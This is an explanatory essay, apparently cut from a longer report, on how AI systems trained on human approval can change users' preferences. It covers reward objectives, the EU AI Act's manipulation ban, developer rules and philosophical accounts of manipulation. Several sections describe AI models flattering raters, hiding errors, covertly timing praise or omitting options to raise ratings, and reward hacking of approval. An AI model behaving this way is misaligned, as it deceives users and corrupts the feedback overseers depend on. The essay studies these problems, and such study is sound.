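The other reason comes from an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he became a poet, he would dislike the life and score each step at −10. Judged by his initial preferences, the best policy is still to turn him into a poet and keep him one. An assistant following this policy would change his preferences to satisfy his earlier ones, and leave him permanently unhappy.

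Carroll and colleagues show that a policy that is best by a person's initial preferences can be arbitrarily bad by the preferences that replace them. People who admire ambition may think the assistant does Derek a service, since he said he wanted poetry more than happiness, but the example doesn't depend on how unhappy he is.

### Eight objectives and their judges

Three of the paper's objectives differ only in which of the person's cognitive states supplies the reward function at step t. Real-time reward evaluates each step with R_θt, the person's reward function at that step, and adds up the results. Initial reward uses R_θ0, their reward function at the start, for every step, and final reward uses R_θH, their reward function at the end. The table shows all eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare.

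| Objective | Whose judgment scores the outcome | Influence it rewards or blocks | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Rewards changes that raise later scores | Converts Bob if the horizon is three steps or more |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Rewards any change that makes the person look back more favourably | Ignores all earlier objections and converts Bob even with one step |
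| Initial reward | The person at the start | Removes the gain from a more lenient judge, but can still reward changes in preferences | Locks in early preferences and makes Derek an unhappy poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the AI | Gives no credit for steering the judge away from that course | Cannot aim for better preferences than those, and still makes Derek a poet |
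| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step | Blocks every policy that alters the natural course of their preferences | Rules out helpful influence and often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step | Blocks influence that pays only later | Allows influence that pays at once, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Depends on the version | Somebody must choose it, and choosing the ambitious Derek makes him a poet |
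| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Permits only influence that no version considers worse than inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Final reward gives the system the most freedom. If it shows Bob one piece of conspiracy content, the converted Bob scores that step at +100, compared with the +10 the original Bob gives if the system does nothing. The system does not need to wait for the third step, because the original Bob's −100 does not count under this objective.

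Under final reward with a horizon of more than one step, the system encourages Derek to be a poet until the last step and then stops. His old ambition returns in time for him to judge the years of poetry, so the preferences of the Derek who disliked them don't count.

The developer might choose the person's judgment under ideal conditions as the privileged reward, as in proposals for extrapolated volition, which a later section discusses. The formal model does not specify what the person would be like under those conditions. Carroll and colleagues mostly restrict their analysis to cognitive states that people can reach, and nobody can reach a state of perfect information and calm.

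ParetoUD is the authors' own proposal. Its name refers to Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability. Write EU_θ(π) for the total score that policy π can expect by the judgment of θ. The policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ the person could reach.

From the policies that pass, the system chooses one that it could not improve for any version of the person without making it worse for another. For example, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Each version of Taylor who has a career prefers that career, but all versions agree that staying stuck is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career. ParetoUD leaves that choice open, even though the choice determines which version of Taylor comes to exist.

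The drawback of giving every version of a person a veto is that it includes versions who would exist only if the AI did something objectionable. A helpful act that the original Bob wants could fail the test because Bob the conspiracy theorist would consider it worse than inaction, even if Bob never becomes a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when no active policy passes the test, developers should reconsider whether to build the system at all. That is a sensible warning for a persuasive news feed, but the same test would also stop many teachers from teaching.

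### Which objective ordinary RLHF resembles

Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF for language models resembles final reward. If the first paragraph of an answer flatters the rater or sounds authoritative, it may change how they judge the rest. The rating depends on the rater's state of mind at the end, so training rewards any wording that leaves them in an approving mood. On this account, flattery and hiding errors are ways to influence the rater before they give a rating.

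The comparison depends on treating each word, or piece of a word, as a separate step and assuming that raters start each answer in the same frame of mind. If a step is a whole reply, the same training looks like myopic reward, because it optimises one reply without planning the rest of the conversation. If a developer learned a user's preferences once and then trained a chatbot on long simulated conversations, the objective would be closer to initial reward. Using reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time resembles real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's tastes at that moment.

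These comparisons also assume that the system can identify a person's cognitive state, that people in the same state change in the same ways, and that training covers all the relevant states. In practice, a reward model mixes the judgments of many people in many moods. Carroll and colleagues regard such a mixture as an accidental form of privileged reward, which still favours one set of judgments although nobody chose that set for a good reason.

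It also matters whether the rater is the person using the system. When a paid annotator rates other people's conversations, training gives the model a direct incentive to influence the annotator, and an incentive to influence the user only as far as this improves the annotator's rating. When users rate their own conversations, the person the model influences is also the one who gives the rating.

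### Short horizons and Theorem 1

A developer might prevent Bob's conversion by making the system plan only one or two steps ahead, since converting him yields more reward only from the third step. But Carroll and colleagues find that shortening the planning horizon can remove some kinds of influence and encourage others.

A short horizon helps in two ways. Training cannot find a plan that takes longer than the horizon, such as slowly building an addiction. Also, influence that causes a loss at first may not have time to make up for it, as in Bob's case.

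However, a system with a short horizon also misses the later harms of its influence. It will show a misleading headline to get a click, even if the headline makes the reader distrust the site later. A system that plans further ahead can learn that the lost trust outweighs the click. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait. But a system that looks far enough ahead to avoid clickbait may also discover that habit-forming videos keep people watching for months.

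Developers may also misjudge how far ahead their system effectively plans. Suppose a video site chooses each video by predicting how long the user will keep watching in that session, then retrains its predictions on the results. The site chooses only one video at a time, but each prediction covers the rest of the session. Carroll and colleagues argue that repeated retraining would eventually produce the same behaviour as planning for the whole session, if the predictions become accurate and the environment stays stable. Real sites only partly meet these conditions.

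Theorem 1 in the paper concerns the opposite choice, a long horizon. It applies to real-time reward in a simple class of cases. The person has two possible reward functions, each action has a certain result, and one available action changes the person permanently from the original function to the other. Let r̄ stand for the average score per step in the long run. Suppose that

r̄(some policy after the change) > r̄(the best policy that never makes the change).

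Then, for any sufficiently long horizon, every optimal policy makes the change.

The proof compares a fixed loss with a gain that keeps growing. If the system loses 1,000 points in total by changing the person and then gains one extra point per step, the change raises its total score after more than 1,000 steps. A stronger objection from the original person increases the number of steps needed, but over a long enough period the added satisfaction can outweigh any finite objection. The theorem does not show that any particular product will manipulate its users, because real people can change back and real systems cannot predict their effects with certainty.

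### Ignoring the reward that comes through changed preferences

Farquhar and colleagues try to remove the incentive to change people's preferences without deciding which preferences are best. They divide the situation into parts that developers can safely reward the system for changing and "delicate" parts. A part is delicate if it is hard to specify a good reward for it and deliberate action can easily damage it, as with a person's political beliefs.

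A path-specific objective gives a recommendation credit for suiting the user's tastes, but not for changing them. The developer first estimates how the user's preferences would develop under some default behaviour. The system then scores each possible action as if the preferences had developed that way. To set the default, the developer can simulate it, use a simple rule for how tastes usually drift, or hold the preferences at their present values.

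In a small example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective plans as if the person will keep blocking the short way, so it goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. It responds to changes in the delicate part, here the person's position, but does not try to cause them.

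Farquhar and colleagues also tested path-specific objectives in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever the system showed them, and the system earned a point for each click. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but it did not stop the drift, because accurate recommendations repeat the topics a user already likes. Random recommendations also caused some drift.

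The method therefore protects people only if their preferences are stable, by which Farquhar and colleagues mean that actions not aimed at changing them are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable because people already face influence from many sides. They also note that this could fail, for instance if the content that most interests a user also radicalises them. This is why Carroll and colleagues count side effects as influence. A reader whose tastes have narrowed may regret it whether or not the system had an incentive to narrow them.

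### Manipulation and education with the same numbers

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the limits of their own model with Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or do nothing. When she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and inaction at +10. Once a nudge has energised her, she scores nudges at +100 and inaction at −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

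Diana's case has the same actions, possible changes of mind and rewards as Bob's, and only the story differs. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone but get Diana off the couch. No rule that uses only the structure and the numbers can do both. An AI that maximizes real-time reward over a horizon of three steps influences both of them, while one that follows ParetoUD leaves both alone.

Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking has the same difficulty, because it requires a true reward to compare with the measured one. Suppose the measured reward is Bob's real-time scores over three steps. Converting him raises the measured total from 30 to 100. If the original Bob's preferences are the true reward, the true total falls from 30 to −300, and the system has hacked its reward. If the converted Bob's preferences are the true reward, the true total rises from −300 to 300, and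 the system has not hacked its reward. The same calculation applies to Diana, so calling one case gaming and the other coaching requires a reason from outside the model.

Hacking can still be identified when all versions of the person agree on what the AI should do. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, the original person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the influenced person scores them at 25 and 20. Both prefer inaction. Yet over three steps, a system that maximises real-time reward influences the person twice and then does nothing, for a total of 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, while constant inaction would earn only 15. The total rises because the influenced person scores both options higher. If either version's scores are applied to all three steps, this policy earns ten points less than constant inaction, so the rise in approval is hacking.

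One objection is that the examples of Bob and Diana omit the details that matter, such as that the conspiracy content is false and exercise is healthy, or that Diana hired a trainer and Bob didn't ask to be converted. Carroll and colleagues accept that these details could separate the cases, but doubt that developers could list every relevant detail and get reliable scores for it. Including the person's cognitive state in the description of the world wouldn't be enough, because someone would still have to decide which version of the person's scores to use.

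They also suggest letting people score the change from one set of preferences to another. The original Bob could then object to the conversion, not just to the content. This would describe his complaint more accurately, but the converted Bob might approve of his conversion, so the disagreement would remain. Knowing whether the system deceived Bob or gave him reasons would help to decide between them, and accounts of manipulation try to draw this kind of distinction.

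### Philosophers on changing preferences

Philosophers discussed this problem in human choices long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit considered the theory that people should act on their present aims, without giving special weight to aims they will have later. Carroll and colleagues see this as close to their initial-reward objective. Parfit also doubted that people can judge their lives from no particular time, because they make every judgment at some moment within the life. This also applies to a rating someone gives at the end of a career.

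Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) deals with adaptive preferences, which unintentionally change to fit what a person can get. The title refers to Aesop's fox, who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Suppose a tenant asks an assistant to help find a flat with a garden, and the assistant fails. If the tenant stops wanting a garden after months of cheerful talk about balconies, they may give the assistant the highest rating. The tenant believes nothing false about the flat, and the higher approval comes entirely from wanting less. Someone who deliberately learns to live within their means may also want less, so the change in desire alone doesn't show that anything went wrong.

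In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul examines choices such as whether to have a child. People cannot know beforehand what the experience will be like for them, and it may change what they care about. Paul argues that they therefore cannot choose rationally in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and comparing their values. Derek faces a similar problem if he has never lived as a poet. His initial approval of the assistant's plan is poorly informed, but he may not be able to become fully informed without becoming someone with different preferences.

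Richard Pettigrew is more optimistic. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he proposes that people choose by a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. If the two versions of Bob receive equal weight, showing conspiracy content averages 0 per step and doing nothing averages −45, so the AI should convert him. Doing nothing scores higher only if the original Bob has more than about 65% of the weight. Pettigrew's theory concerns people's decisions about their own lives, but applying it to Bob shows how much the result depends on the weights. Carroll and colleagues add that someone who revises the weights at every decision may be unable to follow a consistent plan.

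Christoph Fehige's work suggests a different reason to leave Bob alone. He argues that creating a new preference and then satisfying it does no good in itself, and that what matters is avoiding frustrated preferences. The conspiracy theorist's +100s would then add no value, while the original Bob's −100 would remain. But by the same reasoning, a music teacher does no good by teaching a pupil to love the cello, however much pleasure the pupil gets from it, unless the lessons also serve something the pupil already wanted.

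Debates about nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them, come closest to the question of ratings. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as they themselves judge afterwards. Pettigrew replied that the nudge might have manipulated that later judgment, and proposed that people should approve both before and after. Carroll and colleagues describe unambiguous desirability as a generalisation of his test. Converting Bob fails it, but so does nudging Diana, who objects beforehand. Requiring approval at both times protects people from being manipulated into approving of an influence, but it also blocks changes they would be right to welcome later.

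### Later proposals

*Constructive Alignment*, a more recent paper, uses information that the original model leaves out. It divides preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. This can separate Alice's craving for fast food from her commitment to her health, but it does not by itself determine which should take priority. The paper treats alignment as control over how preferences develop, and proposes that changes to them should be coherent, well informed, endorsed on reflection and protected from manipulation.

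There may be no uninfluenced starting preference for a developer to record, because questions can help form the preferences they are meant to measure. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the probabilities are the same. A reward based on someone's initial preferences would then depend partly on how the developer asked the first question.

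*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticises personalised assistants for treating the preferences they infer today as a fixed target. Such an assistant can miss changes in its user and in society. AI's effects on whole populations raise further problems.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people who give different moral judgments when researchers ask them at different times. Some of these changes may be authentic revisions, and others may deserve no weight. If a person first overlooked some of the information and later considered all of it, a developer has a reason to use the later judgment. Technical methods for handling changing preferences therefore depend on knowing why each person changed their mind.

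## Telling persuasion from manipulation: European law and developers' rules

Formal models can't distinguish Bob's conversion from Diana's coaching, so lawmakers and AI developers have tried to describe acceptable influence in words. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation by AI systems. Anthropic has published a constitution for its model Claude, and OpenAI has published its Model Spec.

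An invented fitness assistant helps to compare these rules. Nadia wants to get fitter but dislikes running. The assistant could bring her to enjoy it in three ways:

- **Evidence:** It shows her studies on running and health, and suggests a slower pace that many beginners find pleasant.
- **Timed praise:** It praises her accurately, but at the moments when praise has done most to form habits in other users. She doesn't know about the timing.
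- **Omission:** When she asks what else she could do, it lists only harder sports. It leaves out the swimming pool near her office, which would get her just as fit with less effort.

In each case Nadia enjoys running three months later, has no injuries, and has raised her rating of the assistant from 6 to 9.

### The conditions of Article 5(1)(a)

Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the ban applies only when all its conditions are met at once and a plausible causal chain links the technique to the harm. Because breaches carry the Act's highest fines, the Commission wants authorities to read the ban narrowly. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

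The ban covers companies that supply an AI system and those that use one. It applies only if the system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. Subliminal techniques work outside a person's awareness, as when an image flashes by too fast to notice. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases or weaknesses, and they can count even if the person notices them but cannot resist. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information.

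The technique must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour, so a minor influence is not enough. Authorities normally consider how an average member of the affected group would respond, as in consumer law, but they may look at particular individuals when the manipulation is personalised. This matters when a system targets a few susceptible users, as the simulated therapy chatbot did.

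The distortion must result from the system appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The Commission interprets an informed decision as one that requires knowing the available options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system may affect one's behaviour. The assistant keeps an option from Nadia by omitting the pool, and it keeps her from knowing how it affects her by timing its praise. The Commission also cites a court ruling that accurate information can mislead through its presentation, so the shopping chatbots' paltering might qualify.

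Finally, the behaviour must cause significant harm to someone, or be reasonably likely to. The harm may be physical, psychological or financial, and authorities should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Two of the Commission's examples are close to Nadia's case. The ban covers a well-being chatbot that exploits users' weaknesses and pushes them into excessive exercise without rest or water, with a likely risk of heart attacks. It does not cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it.

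The second example shows that the Act does not ban manipulation as such. Nadia's assistant could manipulate her into a healthy habit without breaking Article 5. The article also does not protect ratings from manipulation. A chatbot that gets a thumbs-up by flattering the user has changed the user's behaviour, but a thumbs-up seldom harms anyone. The ban would have covered the flattering GPT-4o update only if its flattery counted as a prohibited technique and was likely to lead people into seriously harmful decisions.

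The article also concerns behaviour, so a change in what Nadia enjoys matters only if it affects her later decisions. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written while the Act was still a draft, proposed extending the ban to the manipulation of preferences. The final text still concerns behaviour, although the Commission mentions opinions and beliefs when describing how a system can impair a decision.

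### Lawful persuasion and consent

The European Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion. Lawful persuasion may appeal to emotion as well as reason. A persuasive system is open about its aims and how it works, gives accurate information and lets people judge it for themselves. Manipulation is usually covert, and leads people to decisions they might not have made if they had been fully aware of what was influencing them.

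Consent can turn manipulation into persuasion. In the Commission's example, an app that uses subliminal techniques to teach a language is not manipulative if it is open about them and users freely agree. By the same reasoning, timed praise would probably count as persuasion if the assistant had explained its method at the start and Nadia had accepted. Her contentment three months later is not consent, because she still knew nothing about the method.

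The Commission also observes that manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the person's expense, while persuasion aligns both parties' interests. This distinction is hard to apply to a subscription app, because Nadia gets fitter and the company keeps a customer whichever method the assistant used.

### Enforcement so far

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Accounts differ on when authorities could begin to enforce it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2025 for national authorities. In its 2026 review of the prohibited practices, the European Commission gives 2 August 2026 for the enforcement rules and adds that member states were still designating their authorities.

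On that later date, the Commission's AI Office also gained powers over prohibited practices, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Office supervises certain systems built on general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most others. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. They concerned copyright, training data and the safety of general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

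Two more bans took effect in December 2026, one on systems that generate intimate images without consent and one on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), these bans have their own test of whether a provider's safeguards are adequate. The manipulation ban remains in force, but searches that month found no published decision applying it, so we can only guess how a court would treat something as mild as timed praise.

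Emotional reliance may get a separate rule. On 17 September 2026 the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which would require providers of AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use to avoid simulating relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependency. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, points out that lawmakers did not design Article 5 for such relationships, and asks how a provider could test for a harm that may emerge only over time.

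### Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules

The developers' documents apply even to ordinary conversations in which nobody suffers significant harm. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) allows Claude to change people's minds with evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. It may not exploit psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypass a person's rational agency. Anthropic adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

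Anthropic also tells Claude not to flatter people or encourage engagement or reliance for its own sake. It wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because Claude does them good, not because they feel compelled to. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so relying on Claude can be fine, but not if they have said they want to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

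The December 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec bars the model from steering users to pursue its own agenda. Forbidden methods include psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis. A separate honesty rule covers deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. OpenAI wants the model to offer constructive criticism rather than flattery, and not to change its position merely to agree with the user. The model should also support users' ties to other people and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional dependence on itself.

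OpenAI and Anthropic handle users' long-term interests differently. Under OpenAI's rules, if a conversation seems to conflict with the user's broader goals, the model should briefly mention it and then respect the user's decision. Anthropic also values autonomy and warns against paternalism, but its test for reliance is whether the user would endorse it, a judgment the user may never make. Claude has to estimate that judgment, and a wrong estimate could be as paternalistic as the behaviour Anthropic warns against.

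Neither document guarantees how a trained model behaves. For instance, the Anthropic preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested did not select against disempowering replies.

### What philosophers mean by manipulation

In *Technology, Autonomy, and Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence on a person's decisions, meaning influence the person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This explains why people feel used when they discover that someone else had been directing their choice. The usual counterexample is a guilt trip, which can work even when its target sees exactly what is going on.

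On another view, manipulation bypasses reason. Cass Sunstein argues in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016) that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection. Moti Gorin had already argued against such views in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014), on the grounds that a manipulator can work through good reasoning. Nadia, for instance, may carefully weigh every sport on the assistant's list and sensibly choose running, but the assistant has removed the best answer from it.

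Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) handles that case better. He compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with ideal settings: beliefs should be true, desires should fit the person's reasons, and emotions should suit the situation. To manipulate someone is to try to move a lever away from the setting the manipulator regards as ideal. Iago manipulates Othello by stirring up jealousy he knows is groundless. A coach who encourages a runner to take great pride in a slow five kilometres is not manipulating the runner if the coach sincerely thinks the pride is deserved, even if it isn't.

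Micah Carroll, Alan Chan, Henry Ashton and David Krueger (2023) brought these ideas to AI in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, which the Commission cites in its guidelines. They place accounts of manipulation on four axes:

- incentives: whether changing the person would raise the system's reward;
- intent: whether the system behaves as if it were pursuing that change;
- covertness: how far the person is unaware of the influence;
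- harm: how far the person ends up worse off.

Under one proposed definition, a system manipulates when it acts as though it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. The definition does not require harm, so a system could manipulate people for their own good.

### Nadia's three routes under each test

| Test | Evidence | Timed praise | Omission of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
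| Article 5(1)(a) | Lawful persuasion | Perhaps a manipulative technique, but no ban without likely significant harm | Probably a deceptive technique, but no ban without likely significant harm |
| Anthropic's constitution | Allowed | Doubtful: the praise is true, but its timing may exploit a weakness | Not allowed: the answer misleads |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Allowed | Doubtful: depends on whose goal the timing serves | Not allowed: it withholds a material fact |
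| Hidden influence | Not manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Bypassing reason | Not manipulation | Largely manipulation | Unclear: her reasoning works, on a false list |
| Noggle | Not manipulation | Depends on whether her pride exceeds what the run deserves | Manipulation: it produces a false belief |
| The 2023 definition for AI | Not manipulation, because it is open | Manipulation if training selected the timing for its effect | Manipulation if training selected the omission for its effect |

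Every test permits showing her the evidence, at least if the assistant chose it fairly. If it showed her only the studies that favoured running, that would begin to resemble the omission.

The omission fails most of the other tests because Nadia asked a direct question and got a misleading answer. Article 5 would not prohibit it unless running was likely to do her serious harm, though other consumer law, which has no such threshold, might still apply. A legislator can reasonably want this threshold, because a fine of 7% of turnover is too severe for leaving a swimming pool out of an answer. But a developer shouldn't assume that lawfully obtained approval is sound enough to train on.

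Timed praise causes the widest disagreement. Human coaches time their praise too, and nobody calls a good coach manipulative for waiting until a runner has caught her breath. But the assistant has data on many users and a measured estimate of which minute works best, and Nadia can't see any of it. Under the hidden-influence theory, that difference makes the assistant's timing manipulative. For Noggle, it is irrelevant as long as the pride fits the achievement. His view seems closer to how people judge coaches, but it requires someone to decide how much pride a slow run deserves, and there may be no correct answer to check that decision against.

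### Would the influence survive being explained?

Anthropic's warning sign and the Commission's reference to people fully aware of the influences on them suggest reusing the test from the poem with the false author, which is to explain the influence to the rater and see how much of the rating remains. If Nadia learns about the timed praise and lowers her rating from 9 to 8, one of the three points the assistant had gained depended on her not knowing about it.

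The result depends on when the explanation comes. If the assistant had mentioned its omission on the first day, Nadia would have gone to the pool and might have given it a 5 for trying to mislead her. When she learns of it after three months, she loves running and leaves the rating at 9. The assistant passes the late test because its influence has already changed her. In Salvi and colleagues' study, most of the readers who had kept their books likewise stood by their choice after the disclosure. Explaining beforehand is a better safeguard, but it may be impossible if nobody yet knows what the system will learn to do.

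Some influences are objectionable even though they still work after being explained. A gambler can know exactly how a slot machine's irregular payouts keep people playing and still not stop. The EU's lawmakers recognised this when they extended the ban to techniques that people notice but cannot resist. Explanation can also spoil an influence that is acceptable. A nurse who chats to a child to distract him from an injection would ruin the effect by announcing it, yet few parents would object to the distraction.

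The wording of an explanation can itself persuade. In *Placebos without Deception* (2010), Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues gave pills openly described as placebos to patients with irritable bowel syndrome. After three weeks, 59% reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of patients who got no pills. The effect apparently survived disclosure, but the researchers had also told the patients that placebos can produce real improvement through the mind's effect on the body. An assistant could likewise tell Nadia "I timed my praise to help you build the habit you wanted" or "I timed my praise to keep you subscribed". Both explanations might be true, but she would probably rate them differently.

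General notices help people much less than specific explanations, because a person can test an influence only if they learn what the system did to them in particular. The Commission treats a visible label on a chatbot as a way to reduce the risk of deception, but accepts that some techniques may distort behaviour despite the label. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, an AI label did not weaken the effect of agreeable replies.

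### Manipulation without a manipulator

A fitness assistant may send praise at ten past seven without any understanding of why. During training, praise at that time brought higher ratings, which strengthened the behaviour. If manipulation requires a mind that intends to manipulate, the assistant cannot be the manipulator. Only the people who built it could be, and they may not have known about the timing either.

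The ban does not depend on anyone's intention, so the word "purposefully" in the article has to refer to something other than a person's purpose. The European Commission states that a system can learn manipulative techniques that no human wanted. It says one cause is that reinforcement learning from human feedback can be "gamed", and cites the paper by Skalse and colleagues on reward hacking. However, the Commission exempts manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" if the company has taken suitable precautions wherever significant harm is reasonably likely.

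The phrase "as if" in the 2023 definition helps make sense of this. Suppose one assistant sends Nadia praise at ten past seven because, in training, praise at that hour made users more attached to running. Another does so because its server sends all messages then. Nadia's experience is the same. But if users began to respond better at noon, further training would move the first assistant's messages to noon, while the second would keep to its schedule. The first assistant's timing depends on its effect on her, so from outside it would look like a manipulator's behaviour. The same would apply to Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot, whose advice varied with what each user would reward.

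Noggle's account is harder to extend to a trained system, because it compares the influence with the influencer's own ideals, and the system may have none. Someone could use the developer's ideals instead, but then a company that sincerely believed in addictive exercise apps could never count as building a manipulative one. If the standard were Nadia's ideals, the verdict might change as her tastes did.

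Reward hacking requires neither intent nor deception, since the circling boat hacked its reward without either. A behaviour hacks approval if training selected it because it raised ratings in a way the ratings were not meant to reward. Developers can study whether training selected the behaviour for its effect on ratings by changing the reward and watching the behaviour. To judge whether the ratings were meant to reward it, they need to have decided beforehand whether, for example, timed praise is good coaching or a trick.

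## Idealised judgment as the standard

A developer deciding what ratings should reward can ask how the rater would judge under better conditions. Nadia's 9 for the fitness assistant would then be only evidence of the score she would give if she knew about the swimming pool and the timed praise and had thought it over. Philosophers developed this idea as an account of what is good for a person long before anyone proposed it as a goal for AI.

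### Ideal advisers

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by what he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly, at moments when the facts can affect the desire. A desire that survives is rational, and Brandt suggested using the word "good" for what people rationally desire. Only information may change the desire during the test, so he ruled out prestige, rewards, loaded language and artificially induced moods as influences.

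A fully informed person may want things that would not help the person they used to be. A first-time visitor to Rome needs a guidebook that someone who knew everything about the city would not want. In *Facts and Values* (1986), Peter Railton therefore asked what the informed person would want their actual self to want. His best-known example, from another paper of the same year, is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him.

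Michael Smith gave a similar account of reasons for action in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He argued that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational, with true beliefs and with desires that form a coherent whole. In an example Smith took from Gary Watson, a man has lost a squash match and is so angry that he would hit the winner if he went near him. A fully rational version of the man would feel no rage and would happily shake hands, but he would advise the angry man to leave the court.

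Smith also expected that fully rational people would all give the same advice about the same circumstances. If he was right, idealised judgment provides one standard for everybody; otherwise, each rater has their own.

### How the puzzle goes away

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a general definition: something is valuable relative to a person if and only if, and because, the person would have certain attitudes towards it after some process of idealisation. The word "because" settles the question that Socrates put to Euthyphro. The poem is good because the idealised rater approves of it, and the rater is not detecting a quality that the poem already has.

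Let A(x) be the approval that an output x actually gets, and I(x) the approval the same rater would give it under ideal conditions. If A is the measured reward and I is the true reward, the two can again diverge. If an accurate sales forecast would make a user disapprove of ChatGPT's praise for the soggy-cereal café, the praise raises A and lowers I. The praise is then reward hacking, and that conclusion relies only on the user's own judgment.

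If idealised judgment is the standard, actual approval is again evidence of success, and its strength depends on how close the rater is to the ideal conditions. Nobody can observe idealised judgment directly. Asking for a rating after the consequences are known gives the rater some of the missing facts, and removing a time limit allows for some of the missing thought.

Under this standard, whether an output is a hack can depend on the rater. Suppose two users each describe a quarrel with a sister, get the same comforting reply and press thumbs-up. If, on reflection, one would have wanted criticism and the other would still have chosen comfort, the reply hacked only the first user's approval.

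### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI safety, applied idealised judgment to the goals of a future superintelligent machine. He did not want programmers to write their own moral principles into the machine, because those principles might be wrong and nobody could correct them afterwards.

He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but what Yudkowsky calls his volition is for box B. For harder questions, a machine would have to extrapolate Fred's volition from a detailed model of his mind. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is what humanity would want under several changes at once:

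- People know more, as when Fred learns where the diamond is.
- They think faster, and so find the simple plan that another week of thought would have given them.
- They are more like the people they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, the killing is not part of his volition.
- They have developed further together, because people form their views by talking to one another and not alone in a padded cell.

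Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. "Spread" is high when Fred's volition could come out in several ways. "Muddle" is high when his volition contradicts itself, as when he would reject a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the present Fred, who would readily agree with a result at a short distance once he heard the explanation but would find one at a long distance incomprehensible.

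The machine should need much more certainty to impose something than to prevent it. If people's distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand, Yudkowsky sees little reason to fill lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

Yudkowsky offered coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as a starting procedure that humanity's extrapolated wishes could then replace, not as a permanent government. He also warned against using the idea in everyday life. A helpful friend should not extrapolate beyond what the person being helped would readily agree to, because people guess badly at what others want and like to interfere. Anyone who designed a chatbot to override its users in the name of their deeper wishes would need to answer this warning.

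### Approval-directed agents

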